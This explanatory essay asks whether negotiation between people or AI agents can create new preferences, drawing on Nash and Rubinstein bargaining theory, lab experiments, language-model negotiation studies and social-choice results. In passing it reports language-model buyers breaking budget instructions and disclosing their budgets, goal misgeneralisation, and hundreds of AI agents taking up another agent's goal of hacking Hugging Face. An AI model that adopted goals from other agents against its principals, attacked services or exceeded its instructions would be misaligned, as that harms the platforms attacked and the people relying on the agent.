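# Whether negotiation between agents can create new preferences

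## What would count as a new preference

Negotiation is a process in which two or more agents exchange offers in search of a decision that all of them will accept. An agent, as economists and computer scientists use the term, is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Most theories of negotiation take each agent's wants as given and try to predict what deal will follow. *Endogenous Preferences in Negotiations*, the outline of a laboratory experiment, describes behaviour that fits this assumption badly, such as bidding wars in which people bid more than they thought the item was worth at the start. If wants can shift while agents bargain, a negotiation may create new preferences as well as a deal. It is hard to judge whether this happens without first defining a new preference, because the term is used for several quite ordinary things.

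### Two agents and a bicycle

Suppose a buyer and a seller are haggling over a used bicycle. The seller would rather keep it than take less than $100, and the buyer would rather go without than pay more than $160. The seller also owns a lock, worth $10 to the seller and $30 to the buyer.

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another. The buyer, for instance, ranks having the bicycle and being $130 poorer above having no bicycle. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Let *b* be 1 if the bicycle changes hands and 0 if it does not, let *l* do the same for the lock, and let *p* be the price. Then:

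buyer's utility = 160*b* + 30*l* − *p*

seller's utility = *p* − 100*b* − 10*l*

Experimenters set up software negotiators in much the same way. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), each agent's utility is a private weighted sum over the features of a contract, and the same sum determines the worst deal the agent should accept.

The disagreement point is what each party gets if they make no deal. Here the seller keeps the bicycle, the buyer keeps the money, and both utilities are zero. Both do better at any price between $100 and $160, and the bargaining models of John Nash and Ariel Rubinstein predict which price they will agree on. A deal is Pareto-efficient if no change to it would benefit one party without harming the other. Selling the bicycle alone for $130 is not Pareto-efficient, because it gives each side a utility of 30, while selling the bicycle and the lock together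 for $150 would give each 40.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, define a protocol, the rules of a negotiation, by its message types, order of turns and stopping condition. In their basic task, two agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the messages and actions, divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent values the first good at 2 points a unit and the second at 1, and the other agent has the reverse values. An even split of both goods yields a combined 300 points, and the best division yields 400. When agents running on the model Llama 4 Scout negotiated by unstructured chat, their completed deals captured 76 per cent of the available value on average. A fixed format for offers raised that to about 83 per cent. The agents' valuations were the same in both conditions, so a different deal under different rules is not by itself evidence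 of a new preference.

### Four things that look alike

Suppose neither party had thought about the lock until the buyer asked where the seller kept the bicycle at night. They then agree on $150 for both items. The outcome is new and may surprise them both, but neither party's ranking has changed. Both utility functions already placed this deal above the bicycle alone for $130, and anyone who knew those functions could have worked that out before the meeting.

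Now suppose the seller wants an old guitar amplifier and will take $40 off the price in exchange for one. The buyer, who plays no instrument, starts searching flea markets for amplifiers. The amplifier has derived value, meaning it matters to the buyer only because it helps them get what they already want, a cheap bicycle. Someone who saw only the search would think the buyer had developed a new interest in amplifiers. But if the seller withdraws the offer, the search should stop. Continuing to collect amplifiers with nobody left to trade them to would suggest that the buyer had formed a new preference.

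A group preference is the ranking shown by the joint choices of several agents, whether or not any member holds it. Suppose a buyer and a seller are choosing among prices of $110, $130 and $150. The seller likes $150 best and the buyer likes $110 best, but they would settle on $130 every time they met. An observer who saw only the deals might conclude that both prefer moderate prices, but only the pair's joint choices rank $130 first.

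Finally, suppose that after an hour of haggling the buyer would pay $190 for the same bicycle, or would choose it over a model the buyer ranked higher that morning. If the buyer has learned nothing new about either bicycle, this is a preference change, meaning a change in an agent's ranking that new information about the options does not explain. Of these cases, this is the only one in which an agent gains a want it did not have before.

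A changed vote or offer is not enough to show that an agent has a new preference. *MIND* (2026) describes a travel-planning system in which three agents vote on proposals. In one exchange, a voter rejects a demand for accommodation with a review score of 4.0 and suggests something around 3.5. The proposer repeats the demand, and the voter agrees. The paper calls this "fluid preference adaptation". That may be right, but the voter may have ranked 3.5 above 4.0 the whole time, and 4.0 above a failed vote. Similarly, a buyer who offers $120 and ends up paying $150 still prefers to pay less. To tell a concession from a changed preference, one would have to ask the voter afterwards what it would book if it were travelling alone.

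The bicycle example needs only a measurable sense of "prefer", in which a program prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first across suitable situations, whether or not it feels anything. Some readers will object that a program cannot prefer anything, but the word is contested even for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still debate whether the preferences of economics are mental states or a separate theoretical concept. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) grants that for calculators and compilers the goal belongs to the human operator, but argues that talk of goals increasingly helps to describe and predict what AI agents do, and calls for definitions of goals precise enough to measure them.

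### What an AI agent's objective is

An older kind of negotiating program had goals that one could read in its code. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such agents, which run on explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans, with language-model agents, whose behaviour comes from pre-training and is then refined by prompts, memory and tools. For these newer agents, "objective" can mean at least three things. The first is the reward function, the score that a learning agent's training raises. The second is the instruction, the text that specifies the agent's task on a given occasion. The third is whatever the agent's behaviour is in fact directed at, which depends on its policy, the learned rule for turning observations into actions.

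Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, provide an unusually clean case, because they publish the reward function for a buyer agent and also describe what the agent learned. For a completed deal the reward is

*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

where *B* is the buyer's budget, *P* the final price and *C* the seller's cost. In the bicycle case, with a budget of $160, a cost of $100 and a price of $130, the buyer would earn 30/60, or 0.5. Walking away earns 0, and an offer above the budget ends the episode with a penalty of −1. The formula has no term for opening offers or for turns of phrase.

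The model acquired firm habits during training. Before training, it tended to open close to its budget. Given $56 to spend on a product listed at $70, it opened at $50 and jumped to $56 on its next turn, treating the budget as a target. After training, it opened the same negotiation at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, said this was its best offer, and got the product for $30. The reward function stayed the same throughout training, but the model's opening offers first fell so low that sellers walked out, then rose somewhat, and fell again once it had become more persuasive.

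The agent's low opening offers more likely have derived value than reflect a new preference, since they lead to low prices and low prices earn reward. Testing this would require placing the agent where low openings lose it money and seeing whether the habit persists. Liu and colleagues tried the agent against a stronger seller, the model GPT-5.4, and its rate of completed deals fell from 92 per cent to 75. But it still earned more than twice the reward of the next-best buyer. Because low openings still earned it reward there, the result does not show whether the agent values them for their own sake.

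An agent's policy can also differ from its instructions. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) told buyer agents to get the lowest possible price within a budget and to reject anything above it. Of the nine models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, GPT-4o-mini broke the budget in fewer than 0.4 per cent of cases and the small model Qwen2.5-7B in nearly 12 per cent. Several models with generous budgets paid more than the list price, often after telling the seller their budget. Across all the models, larger budgets went with smaller discounts. Zhu and colleagues attribute this behaviour to unstable decision-making and poor instruction-following. The behaviour alone might suggest a liking for closing deals, which the instructions don't mention, but a ranking that appears only when a model loses track of its task is a weak candidate for a preference.

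A policy may also contain a goal that nobody has noticed. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent that did well in training competently pursues a different goal in new surroundings. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows how this can arise when two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose the cheapest bicycle in training was always the oldest one. An agent that seeks cheap bicycles and an agent that seeks old ones will act identically until a seller offers a cheap new one. If the agent turns it down, the negotiation may seem to have created a preference for old bicycles that the agent already had. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore infers trained agents' preferences by running them in environments they did not meet in training. A measurement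 taken before a negotiation also needs to cover such environments, or it will miss preferences the agent already has.

Goals can also pass from one agent to another. Levine reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the goal came from another AI agent, not from any human. The goal was therefore new relative to the human's instruction. It may not have been new relative to the policy, because an agent disposed to go along with plausible requests can take on a new goal without any change in that disposition.

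### How the question becomes empty

Suppose the buyer pays $130 for the bicycle, sells it back for $120, and buys it again for $130. If the buyer's utility depends only on what it finally owns, and it prefers more money to less, no fixed utility function fits these trades, because the purchases imply that the bicycle is worth at least $130 to the buyer and the resale implies that it is worth at most $120. One might conclude that the buyer's preference changed twice.

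But the contradiction disappears if utility can depend on the whole history of what happened. Perhaps the buyer enjoys owning a bicycle for an afternoon and then giving it up. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* states, any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function. If we give the exact history of what the agent did a utility of 1 and every other history a utility of 0, the agent has maximised its utility perfectly. Sometimes this kind of explanation is sensible. In an example from AI Impacts, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not been swindled. More often, such an explanation is uninformative. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The shopper may like apples better, or may have a degenerate utility function that rewards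 exactly this sequence, and we can't tell which from the purchases alone.

The usual standards of consistency give little help here. The independence axiom, for example, requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when the same third outcome is mixed into both. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that if outcomes are whole histories, the gambles attached to two different actions share no outcomes, because every history includes the action that led to it. An agent can then violate the axiom and still choose without difficulty. Running copies of a program through thousands of different histories also helps little. It yields far more data, but one can still fit all the data by assigning a 1 to whatever the program does after each history and a 0 to everything else.

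If any utility function can be fitted to an agent's choices, no observation can settle whether negotiation creates new preferences. A sceptic can say that no preference ever changes, since the buyer always wanted to value the bicycle at $160 before noon and at $190 after it. An enthusiast can fit a new utility function to every moment and find new preferences everywhere.

A researcher can avoid this problem by fixing what utility ranges over before looking at the behaviour. In the bicycle example, that might be the final holdings, meaning who has the bicycle, who has the lock, and how much money each person has. The purchase and resale then contradict a fixed utility function, so it is meaningful to say that something changed. But if the list is too short, an old preference can look new. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that reward functions defined on momentary states cannot easily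 express a desire to keep a promise. Suppose the seller agrees to $130 and then demands $140, and the buyer, who would happily have paid $140 an hour earlier, leaves in disgust. Judged by final holdings, the buyer's preferences have changed, but it is at least as likely that the buyer minded broken promises all along. The list should therefore include things like broken promises where they might plausibly matter, as long as the researcher writes it down before looking at the behaviour.

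### Telling a change from its imitations

The obvious test is to measure the buyer's preferences before and after the negotiation, using ratings, rankings, prices or choices. Both measurements should concern choices the buyer would make alone, so that a concession to this particular seller is not mistaken for a changed preference. *Endogenous Preferences in Negotiations* calls measurement the main difficulty, because researchers cannot observe preferences directly or elicit them reliably several times from the same person. Its proposed experiment asks participants how much they would want in return for slightly worse terms on one item of the agreement they have reached, and how much they would pay for slightly better terms on it. A gap between the two answers may reveal the reference point from which they now judge the deal. If the agent is software, researchers can also copy it, question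 one copy and send the other to negotiate.

Even so, the measurement may be noisy. Albayaydh and Zhao ran an auction in which a bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it, and they set that value at 90 for the strongest bidder. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one of 30, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. Measuring the second model before and after a negotiation could therefore show a ten-point shift that the negotiation did not cause. A study needs a control group that answers the same questions at the same interval without interacting with anyone, and only movement beyond that group's is evidence of an effect.

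A control group can show that negotiating had an effect, but not which part of the negotiation caused it. To find out which part, researchers assign agents at random to different negotiations. For example, some buyers might face a seller who opens at $250 and yields slowly, and others a seller who opens at $150 and hardly moves. Without random assignment the comparison would be misleading, because buyers who already love the bicycle are likely to stay through a longer negotiation.

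A new preference should also outlast the negotiation. A buyer who would pay $190 at the end of a heated hour but only $160 the following week was probably just caught up in the bargaining. Testing language-model agents takes more care because, as Bădică and colleagues point out, a model uses a fact from its prompt only in the current session, while fine-tuning (further training) alters the model itself. A shift that survives in a fresh session without any record of the negotiation is a change in the model, whereas one that disappears when the experimenter deletes the transcript is an effect of the conversation. An agent with a stored memory is an intermediate case, and researchers should state whether they count the memory as part of the agent.

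The hardest check is whether new information explains the change. Suppose the buyer's limit of $160 is the bicycle's expected value. The buyer values the bicycle at $200 if the frame is sound and $40 if it is cracked, and puts the chance of a sound frame at 75 per cent, so the expected value is 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 160. During the haggling the seller produces a mechanic's report, and the buyer raises that estimate to 90 per cent, which raises the expected value to 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 40 = 184. The buyer now accepts a price of $170, which they would have refused before, although their utilities of $200 and $40 have not changed.

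Choices alone cannot show whether an agent's preferences or its beliefs have changed. As *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) explains, we cannot infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour without knowing its beliefs, or its beliefs without knowing something about its preferences. An experimenter can partly separate the two by giving the mechanic's report to buyers who do not negotiate. If their limits also rise to $184, the report accounts for the change. But a seller's stubbornness is also information, since sellers tend to hold out for more when the bicycle is good, and the experimenter cannot give that information to the other buyers in a report.

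One remedy is to have people trade tokens that the experimenter will redeem at a known price, so that they have nothing to learn about what the tokens are worth. Economists call this method induced value. It also leaves very little room for a preference to change, so the experiment proposed in *Endogenous Preferences in Negotiations* would run negotiations both with and without induced values.

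## What bargaining theory says agents with fixed utilities will agree

Bargaining theory takes the parties' preferences as fixed, so it can show how much of a deal follows from those preferences alone. Economists long doubted that utilities could fully determine the deal. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory, attributed the outcome to psychological traits of the bargainers, which they did not model (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, 1989). John Nash departed from that view in 1950.

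### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who both stand to gain from a deal. He assumed that they are highly rational, bargain equally well and know each other's tastes completely. He gave each a utility function that reflects their attitudes to risk as well as their rankings of outcomes. If someone is indifferent between a sure $25 and a coin toss for $100 or nothing, the utility of $25 must lie halfway between the utilities of $0 and $100. The scale is arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten leaves the preferences they represent unchanged.

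Nash did not model the haggling. He set out conditions that the agreement should meet, which Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, restate as four:

- The deal is Pareto-efficient.
- If the situation is the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility.
- Rescaling a party's utility function does not change the deal.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen does not change the deal.

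Only one rule satisfies all four. The parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over disagreement,

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are their utilities from the deal and *d*₁ and *d*₂ their utilities at the disagreement point.

The proof starts by rescaling both utility functions so that disagreement gives each party 0 and the deal with the largest product gives each party 1. No available deal can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that usually gave the parties the (1, 1) deal and occasionally the other one would have a product above 1, which is the maximum. The next step adds imaginary options to make the set symmetric between the parties, still with no pair of utilities adding up to more than 2. In this larger set, (1, 1) is the only deal that satisfies efficiency and symmetry. Removing the imaginary options leaves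 (1, 1) available, so it must also be the deal in the real situation.

Suppose A and B can divide $100 if they agree how, and get nothing if they don't. If each party's utility is simply the money it receives, the product is *x*(100 − *x*), where *x* is A's share, and the largest product comes from an even split. Now let B's utility be the square root of the money instead. The product becomes

*x* × √(100 − *x*)

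which is largest when *x* = 2(100 − *x*). A gets about $66.67 and B about $33.33. B does worse because B is more afraid of ending up with nothing: B would swap a coin toss for the whole $100 for a sure $25, while A would want $50. This is meant as a prediction about rational bargainers, and few people would call it fair.

B prefers more money to less in both versions, so B's ranking of sure amounts is the same. Only B's attitude to gambles differs, and that difference moves the deal by almost $17. An instruction to get as much money as possible therefore does not yet determine a Nash solution for an AI agent, because it does not specify which gambles the agent should accept.

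The agreement also depends on the disagreement point. If both parties again have linear utilities, but A receives $20 and B nothing without a deal, the product becomes (*x* − 20)(100 − *x*), which is largest when A gets $60. Each party then ends up $40 better off than without a deal. The same calculation applied to the bicycle and lock gives a price of $150.

### Rubinstein's alternating offers

In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein modelled the process of haggling. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of language-model agents bargaining in supply chains, still treats his model as canonical. In it, A proposes how to divide a sum worth 1. B accepts, or rejects the proposal and makes a counter-offer one period later, and they keep taking turns until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. A share received one period late is worth only δ₁ times as much to A and δ₂ times as much to B, so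 a δ close to 1 describes a patient bargainer.

Let *x* be what A gets when A proposes, and *y* what B gets when B proposes. A has no reason to offer B more than B could get by waiting, and B will not accept less, so

1 − *x* = δ₂*y*

By the same reasoning, when it is B's turn to propose,

1 − *y* = δ₁*x*

Solving the two equations gives

*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

With δ₁ = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.8, A's share is 0.2/0.28, or about 0.714. B accepts the remaining 0.286 at once, because B's best counter-offer would get it 0.357 a period later, which is worth 0.8 × 0.357 = 0.286 now. Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome in which both parties' plans make sense at every stage, including stages that the negotiation never reaches. This requirement rules out bluffs, such as a threat to walk away that a party would not want to carry out.

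A's advantage comes mostly from patience and partly from going first. If B made the opening offer, A would get 0.643. The effect of going first shrinks as the parties respond faster, and A's share approaches 0.68 whoever starts.

Nash and Rubinstein began from different assumptions, but their answers are closely related. Binmore and colleagues describe a version of Rubinstein's model in which nobody minds waiting, but every refusal carries a small risk of ending the talks for good. As that risk shrinks towards zero, the deal approaches the Nash solution. This is the best evidence the theory offers that fixed utilities can determine a deal, since a plausible way of haggling leads to the same deal as Nash's abstract conditions.

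### Surprising deals that the utilities already imply

Suppose A and B must settle two issues, each of which they can divide in any proportion. All of the first issue is worth 8 to A and 3 to B, and all of the second is worth 2 to A and 7 to B. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 5. If A takes all of the first and B takes all of the second, A gets 8 and B gets 7. The second deal is the Nash solution, and the product of their utilities is 56, compared with 25 for the even split.

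The second issue is worth 2 to A throughout the talks. A argues for half of it in the morning but has given it up completely by the afternoon, because the other half of the first issue is worth 4 to A. An observer might think A had stopped caring about the second issue.

Nash himself worked through a more tangled case, in which two people called Bill and Jack barter without money:

| Item | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
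|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

In the solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The ball is an odd thing to trade, because it is among the things Jack values least and Bill would rather keep it. Bill gives it up because he gains so much from the trade and has no money to compensate Jack. If he kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, and their product would fall from 60 to 56. The utilities in the table explain the whole trade, though someone who saw only the exchange might conclude that Jack had developed a new preference for the ball.

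### Same utilities, different deals

In these examples the utilities determine the deal, but often they don't.

In the case where A gets $20 without a deal, the answer of $60 is right if the $20 is what A receives when the talks collapse by accident. If instead A can walk out at any moment and collect $20 elsewhere, and both parties are equally patient and respond quickly, the split is about $50 each, according to Binmore and colleagues. A's threat to leave is not credible, because A would be giving up $50 to get $20. An outside offer changes the split only if it is more than A would get by staying. With an outside offer of $70, A gets about $70, whereas treating the $70 as a disagreement point would give A $85.

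The form of the cost of delay can matter even more. Suppose that A makes the first offer and that each party pays a fixed amount for every round of talks, rather than losing a percentage of its share. If A pays $1 a round and B pays $2, A takes the entire $100. If A pays $2 and B pays $1, A gets $1, even though both parties value money exactly as before.

There may also be many equilibria, meaning combinations of plans in which neither party can do better by changing its own plan alone. In a game that Nash studied in 1953, each party names a demand once, and both get what they demanded if the total is no more than the sum available. If the sum is $100, any split is an equilibrium. For example, if A is sure that B will demand $73, A does best by demanding $27, and $73 is B's best demand if B expects that. Nash narrowed down the equilibria by making the parties slightly unsure how much money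 there is, which again leads to his solution.

Some changes to Rubinstein's model also remove its unique equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues show that with three parties taking turns, any division can be an equilibrium as long as δ is at least one half. The same happens with two parties if they can divide a dollar only into whole cents and δ is above 0.99. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the parties play a separate game during each period without agreement. If both parties are patient enough, there can be many equilibria, some with long and wasteful delays, even though both are rational and fully informed.

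Binmore and colleagues consider the whole-cents case unusual because the smallest unit of money is normally negligible compared with the cost of waiting. The reverse may be true for software, because two programs that trade offers several times a second lose almost nothing by waiting for another round. Their δ would be above 0.99 unless a designer added a deadline or a charge for delay. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* notes that δ has a different economic meaning when both bargainers are language models.

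### Expectations can decide the deal

Experimenters have tested whether utilities are enough to predict an agreement by having people bargain over lottery tickets. Each player has a personal cash prize, and a player with 40 per cent of the tickets has a 40 per cent chance of winning it. Each player wins either the prize or nothing, so the chance of winning can serve as the player's utility, whatever their attitude to risk. The Nash solution is therefore an even split of the tickets, whatever the size of each prize.

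In an experiment that Roth and Malouf review, one player could win $1.25 and the other $3.75. When players knew only their own prize, they split the lottery tickets almost evenly. When they knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got 34.6 percentage points more of the tickets on average. The available utilities were the same in both conditions.

Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, suspected that the players' expectations of each other were responsible, so they manipulated those expectations. One player in each pair had a $40 prize and the other a $10 prize. In each game both players stated a demand, and if the demands were incompatible, each player could repeat their own or accept the other's offer. Players in two of the groups spent their first 15 games facing a computer, which they took to be other people. The computer pushed for an even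 split of the tickets in one group and a 20–80 split in the other, which gives both players an expected $8. The players then bargained with each other for ten more games, and could see how their opponents had behaved in the last five games against the computer.

In those ten games, the $40 players who had reached agreement got an average of 49.7 per cent of the tickets in the even-split group and 27.3 per cent in the 20–80 group. In a third group, which had never faced the computer, they got 43.2 per cent. The groups' results did not converge as they played. Each group had only ten people, but the differences were large.

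This can happen without any change in what people want. Suppose a $40 player demands half of the tickets and the opponent demands 80 per cent. Accepting the opponent's offer gives the player 20 per cent for certain. Repeating the demand gives 50 per cent if the opponent backs down and nothing otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if the opponent is less than 60 per cent likely to hold firm. After meeting 15 opponents who never backed down, it is sensible for the player to accept.

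The players may have cared about fairness as well as their own chance of winning. That would explain the earlier result with $1.25 and $3.75 quite well, since people cannot aim for equal winnings if they don't know the other prize. It explains Roth and Schoumaker's experiment less well, because all three groups had the same prizes and the same information about them. The players' expectations are enough to account for the results, but the first 15 games may also have changed their idea of a fair split. The data cannot rule this out, because nobody asked the players afterwards what they would choose with no opponent to worry about.

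Agents often don't know each other's utilities either, which makes the Nash solution a poor guide to what they should do. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a language-model buyer and seller submit a bid and an asking price in each round, and trade halfway between the two as soon as the bid is high enough. The paper compares results with the Nash solution but calls it a baseline, not the equilibrium of this protocol. In related games where only one side has private information, theory predicts that the better-informed side will capture most of the gain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also reports that language models can depart systematically from equilibrium. It cites a study by Hasija and Castillo (2025) in which agents did better as buyers than as suppliers because of anchoring, the influence of an early number on later ones.

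### Paying someone to play differently

Agents can also change a game before they play it by making binding promises to pay each other for particular actions. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, found that such promises do not always lead to an efficient outcome, even when everyone is fully informed and contracts cost nothing.

Turrini (2018), in *Endogenous games with goals*, considers artificial agents that put an assigned goal first and low costs second, and that can promise to cover part of each other's costs. In his example, two agents each control a light switch. Agent *a* wants *b*'s switch to be on, and *b* wants both switches on. It costs *a* 5 to turn its switch on and 4 to turn it off, while *b* pays 2 either way. Without a promise from *b*, *a* turns its switch off because that costs less, and *b* misses its goal. If *b* promises to cover 3 of the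 cost of switching on, *a* pays only 2 to turn its switch on and does so, and both agents achieve their goals. The arrangement is not quite stable, because *b* could get the same result by promising any smaller amount above 1.

Agent *a* cares only about *b*'s switch and its own costs, not about the position of its own switch. It now behaves as if it had reversed its preference between on and off, but it values having its switch on only because of *b*'s promise, and would stop doing so if *b* withdrew it. In Turrini's model, no payment can persuade an agent to give up its goal.

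The promise changes the numbers in the payoff table because the outcome now includes a payment from *b* to *a*. Both agents still value payments and goals just as they did before, though this is easy to miss when the game is written as a table. Committing to a tougher preference before the talks start would be different, because it would change the bargainer's preferences as well as the game.

### What the objectives can be said to imply

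The parties' utilities, which include their attitudes to risk, seldom determine a particular deal on their own. They might do so when combined with what each party gets if talks fail (the disagreement point), the bargaining protocol, what each party loses through delay, what each party knows and expects, and, where several equilibria remain, whatever leads the parties to one of them. None of these additions is a new preference, so a deal that follows from them and the utilities gives no reason to think that anyone's preferences have changed.

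An AI agent's objective may leave out part of the list. For example, an agent that maximises the expected value of Liu and colleagues' reward formula has a definite attitude to risk, but the formula doesn't penalise delay. An instruction to get the lowest possible price specifies even less. Whatever fills the gap, such as a habit from training or a limit on the number of rounds, will affect the deal. The list also assumes that each party has one consistent ranking of outcomes, which a party made up of several people or programs may lack.

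A researcher who can attribute any expectations to the parties can explain almost any split of $100, just as one who can define utility over whole histories can explain any behaviour. Explaining a split by the parties' expectations is therefore informative only if the researcher measures those expectations separately, or controls them as Roth and Schoumaker did.

Fixed utilities rule out some deals. For the bicycle and lock together, the seller will not knowingly accept less than $110, and the buyer will not knowingly pay more than $190. If a buyer who knew the facts paid $195, a changed preference could explain it, but so could a mistake, like those of the language models that overspent their budgets in Zhu and colleagues' tests. A price of $125 or $170 fits the original utilities and probably reflects patience, expectations and the protocol more than any change in preferences.

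But a price within the range does not show that preferences stayed fixed, because fixed preferences are an assumption of the models. If the haggling raised the bicycle's value to the buyer from $160 to $190, and the two still settled on $150 for the bicycle and lock, the record of the sale would be the same as if the buyer's preferences had not changed.

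## When a group ranks options in a way none of its members does

Households, firms and teams of programs also negotiate, and such a group may have no consistent ranking of its options. Suppose three flatmates want a bicycle to share and decide everything by majority vote.

| Flatmate | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Road | Mountain | Folding |
| Ben | Mountain | Folding | Road |
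| Cleo | Folding | Road | Mountain |

Ana and Cleo outvote Ben to rank the road bicycle above the mountain bicycle. Ana and Ben outvote Cleo to rank the mountain bicycle above the folding one, and Ben and Cleo outvote Ana to rank the folding one above the road bicycle. Each flatmate can rank the three bicycles from best to worst, but the household's votes produce no such ranking because each bicycle loses to one of the others. Political scientists call this a majority cycle.

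Suppose the household owns the road bicycle, and a majority will always pay $5 to swap for a bicycle it ranks higher. A dealer can sell it the folding bicycle, then the mountain bicycle, then the road bicycle again, leaving the flatmates where they started with $15 less. They seem to the dealer to keep changing their minds, though none of them does. The order of voting also decides the result, because if two bicycles face each other first and the winner faces the third, the third always wins.

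Cycles cannot arise among an odd number of voters if the options lie on a scale and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Preferences over prices usually fit this pattern, so a committee is less likely to end up in a cycle when negotiating a price than when choosing what to buy.

### Consistent members, inconsistent group

Majority votes can be inconsistent about facts as well as preferences. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a device meant to prevent electrocution. Each worker supports buying it only if the danger is serious, the device would work and they can bear to go without the rise.

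| Question | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would the guard work? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the loss of pay bearable? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should we give up the rise? | No | No | No | No |

The workers unanimously reject the sacrifice if they vote on it directly, but if they vote on each of the three reasons and let those results decide, the company makes a sacrifice that they all oppose.

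A better voting rule would not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always give a group complete and logically consistent judgements if it must work for any combination of individually rational views, treat all members alike, and treat all propositions alike. They compare this with Kenneth Arrow's older theorem, which sets similar limits on combining rankings.

Real groups cope by relaxing one of the requirements. They may give a chair the final say, vote only on the reasons, or leave a question open unless a large majority agrees. With *k* questions, the group's answers are sure to be consistent if it adopts only those that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members then reject each adopted answer, so at least one member accepts them all, and that member's answers are consistent. The three workers face four questions, so an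 answer would need more than three-quarters support, which means all three must agree. They would reject the sacrifice and have no collective view on any of the reasons.

### When the group's utility is a weighted sum

Other groups choose as coherently as a single person. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about what such a group's utility function must look like. It assumes that every member ranks gambles by their expected utility, that the group does so too, and that they all assign the same probabilities to events. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. The group's utility must then have the form that Mongin (1994) gives:

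*U* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*

where the *u*s are the members' utilities, the *a*s are fixed weights and *b* is a constant.

If two gambles give every member the same expected utility, all the members are indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's utility can therefore depend only on the members' utilities. If a coin toss decides between two gambles, each member's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities from the two gambles, and the same is true of the group. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant averages in this way for every pair of gambles.

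The indifference condition alone allows negative weights, and a group with only negative weights would prefer whatever all its members dislike. A stronger condition rules this out by requiring the group to prefer one gamble to another whenever every member does.

Even with positive weights, a group can rank options in a way that none of its members does. Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing between a road bicycle, a hybrid and a mountain bicycle. Ana's utilities are 10, 8 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 8 and 10. With equal weights the totals are 10, 16 and 10, so the pair ranks the hybrid first although neither of them does. But anyone who knew their utilities and the weights could have calculated this ranking. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, treats the theorem as a general link between the decisions of a group of rational agents and those of its members. Read that way, the theorem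 is the strongest formal reason to think that nothing new appears at the group level.

The members can negotiate the weights, because the utilities do not determine them. If Ana's utility counts five times as much as Ben's, the totals become 50, 48 and 10, and the pair buys the road bicycle. An outsider might mistake this change in bargaining power for a new taste for road bicycles.

### Members who disagree about the facts

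Fixed weights no longer suit the members if their beliefs differ. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagines that Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake looks, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot will see it as red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will see it as green.

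An even split gives each of them 20. They would both rather instruct the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own estimates.

No robot with fixed weights can carry out this plan and get them both 27. If Alice's weight is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*, the robot gives Alice everything when *r* is above two-thirds, gives Bob everything when it is below one-third, and splits the cake in between. The colour makes no difference. (At exactly one-third or two-thirds the robot is indifferent between two of the options, but breaking the tie by colour doesn't get both of them 27 either.)

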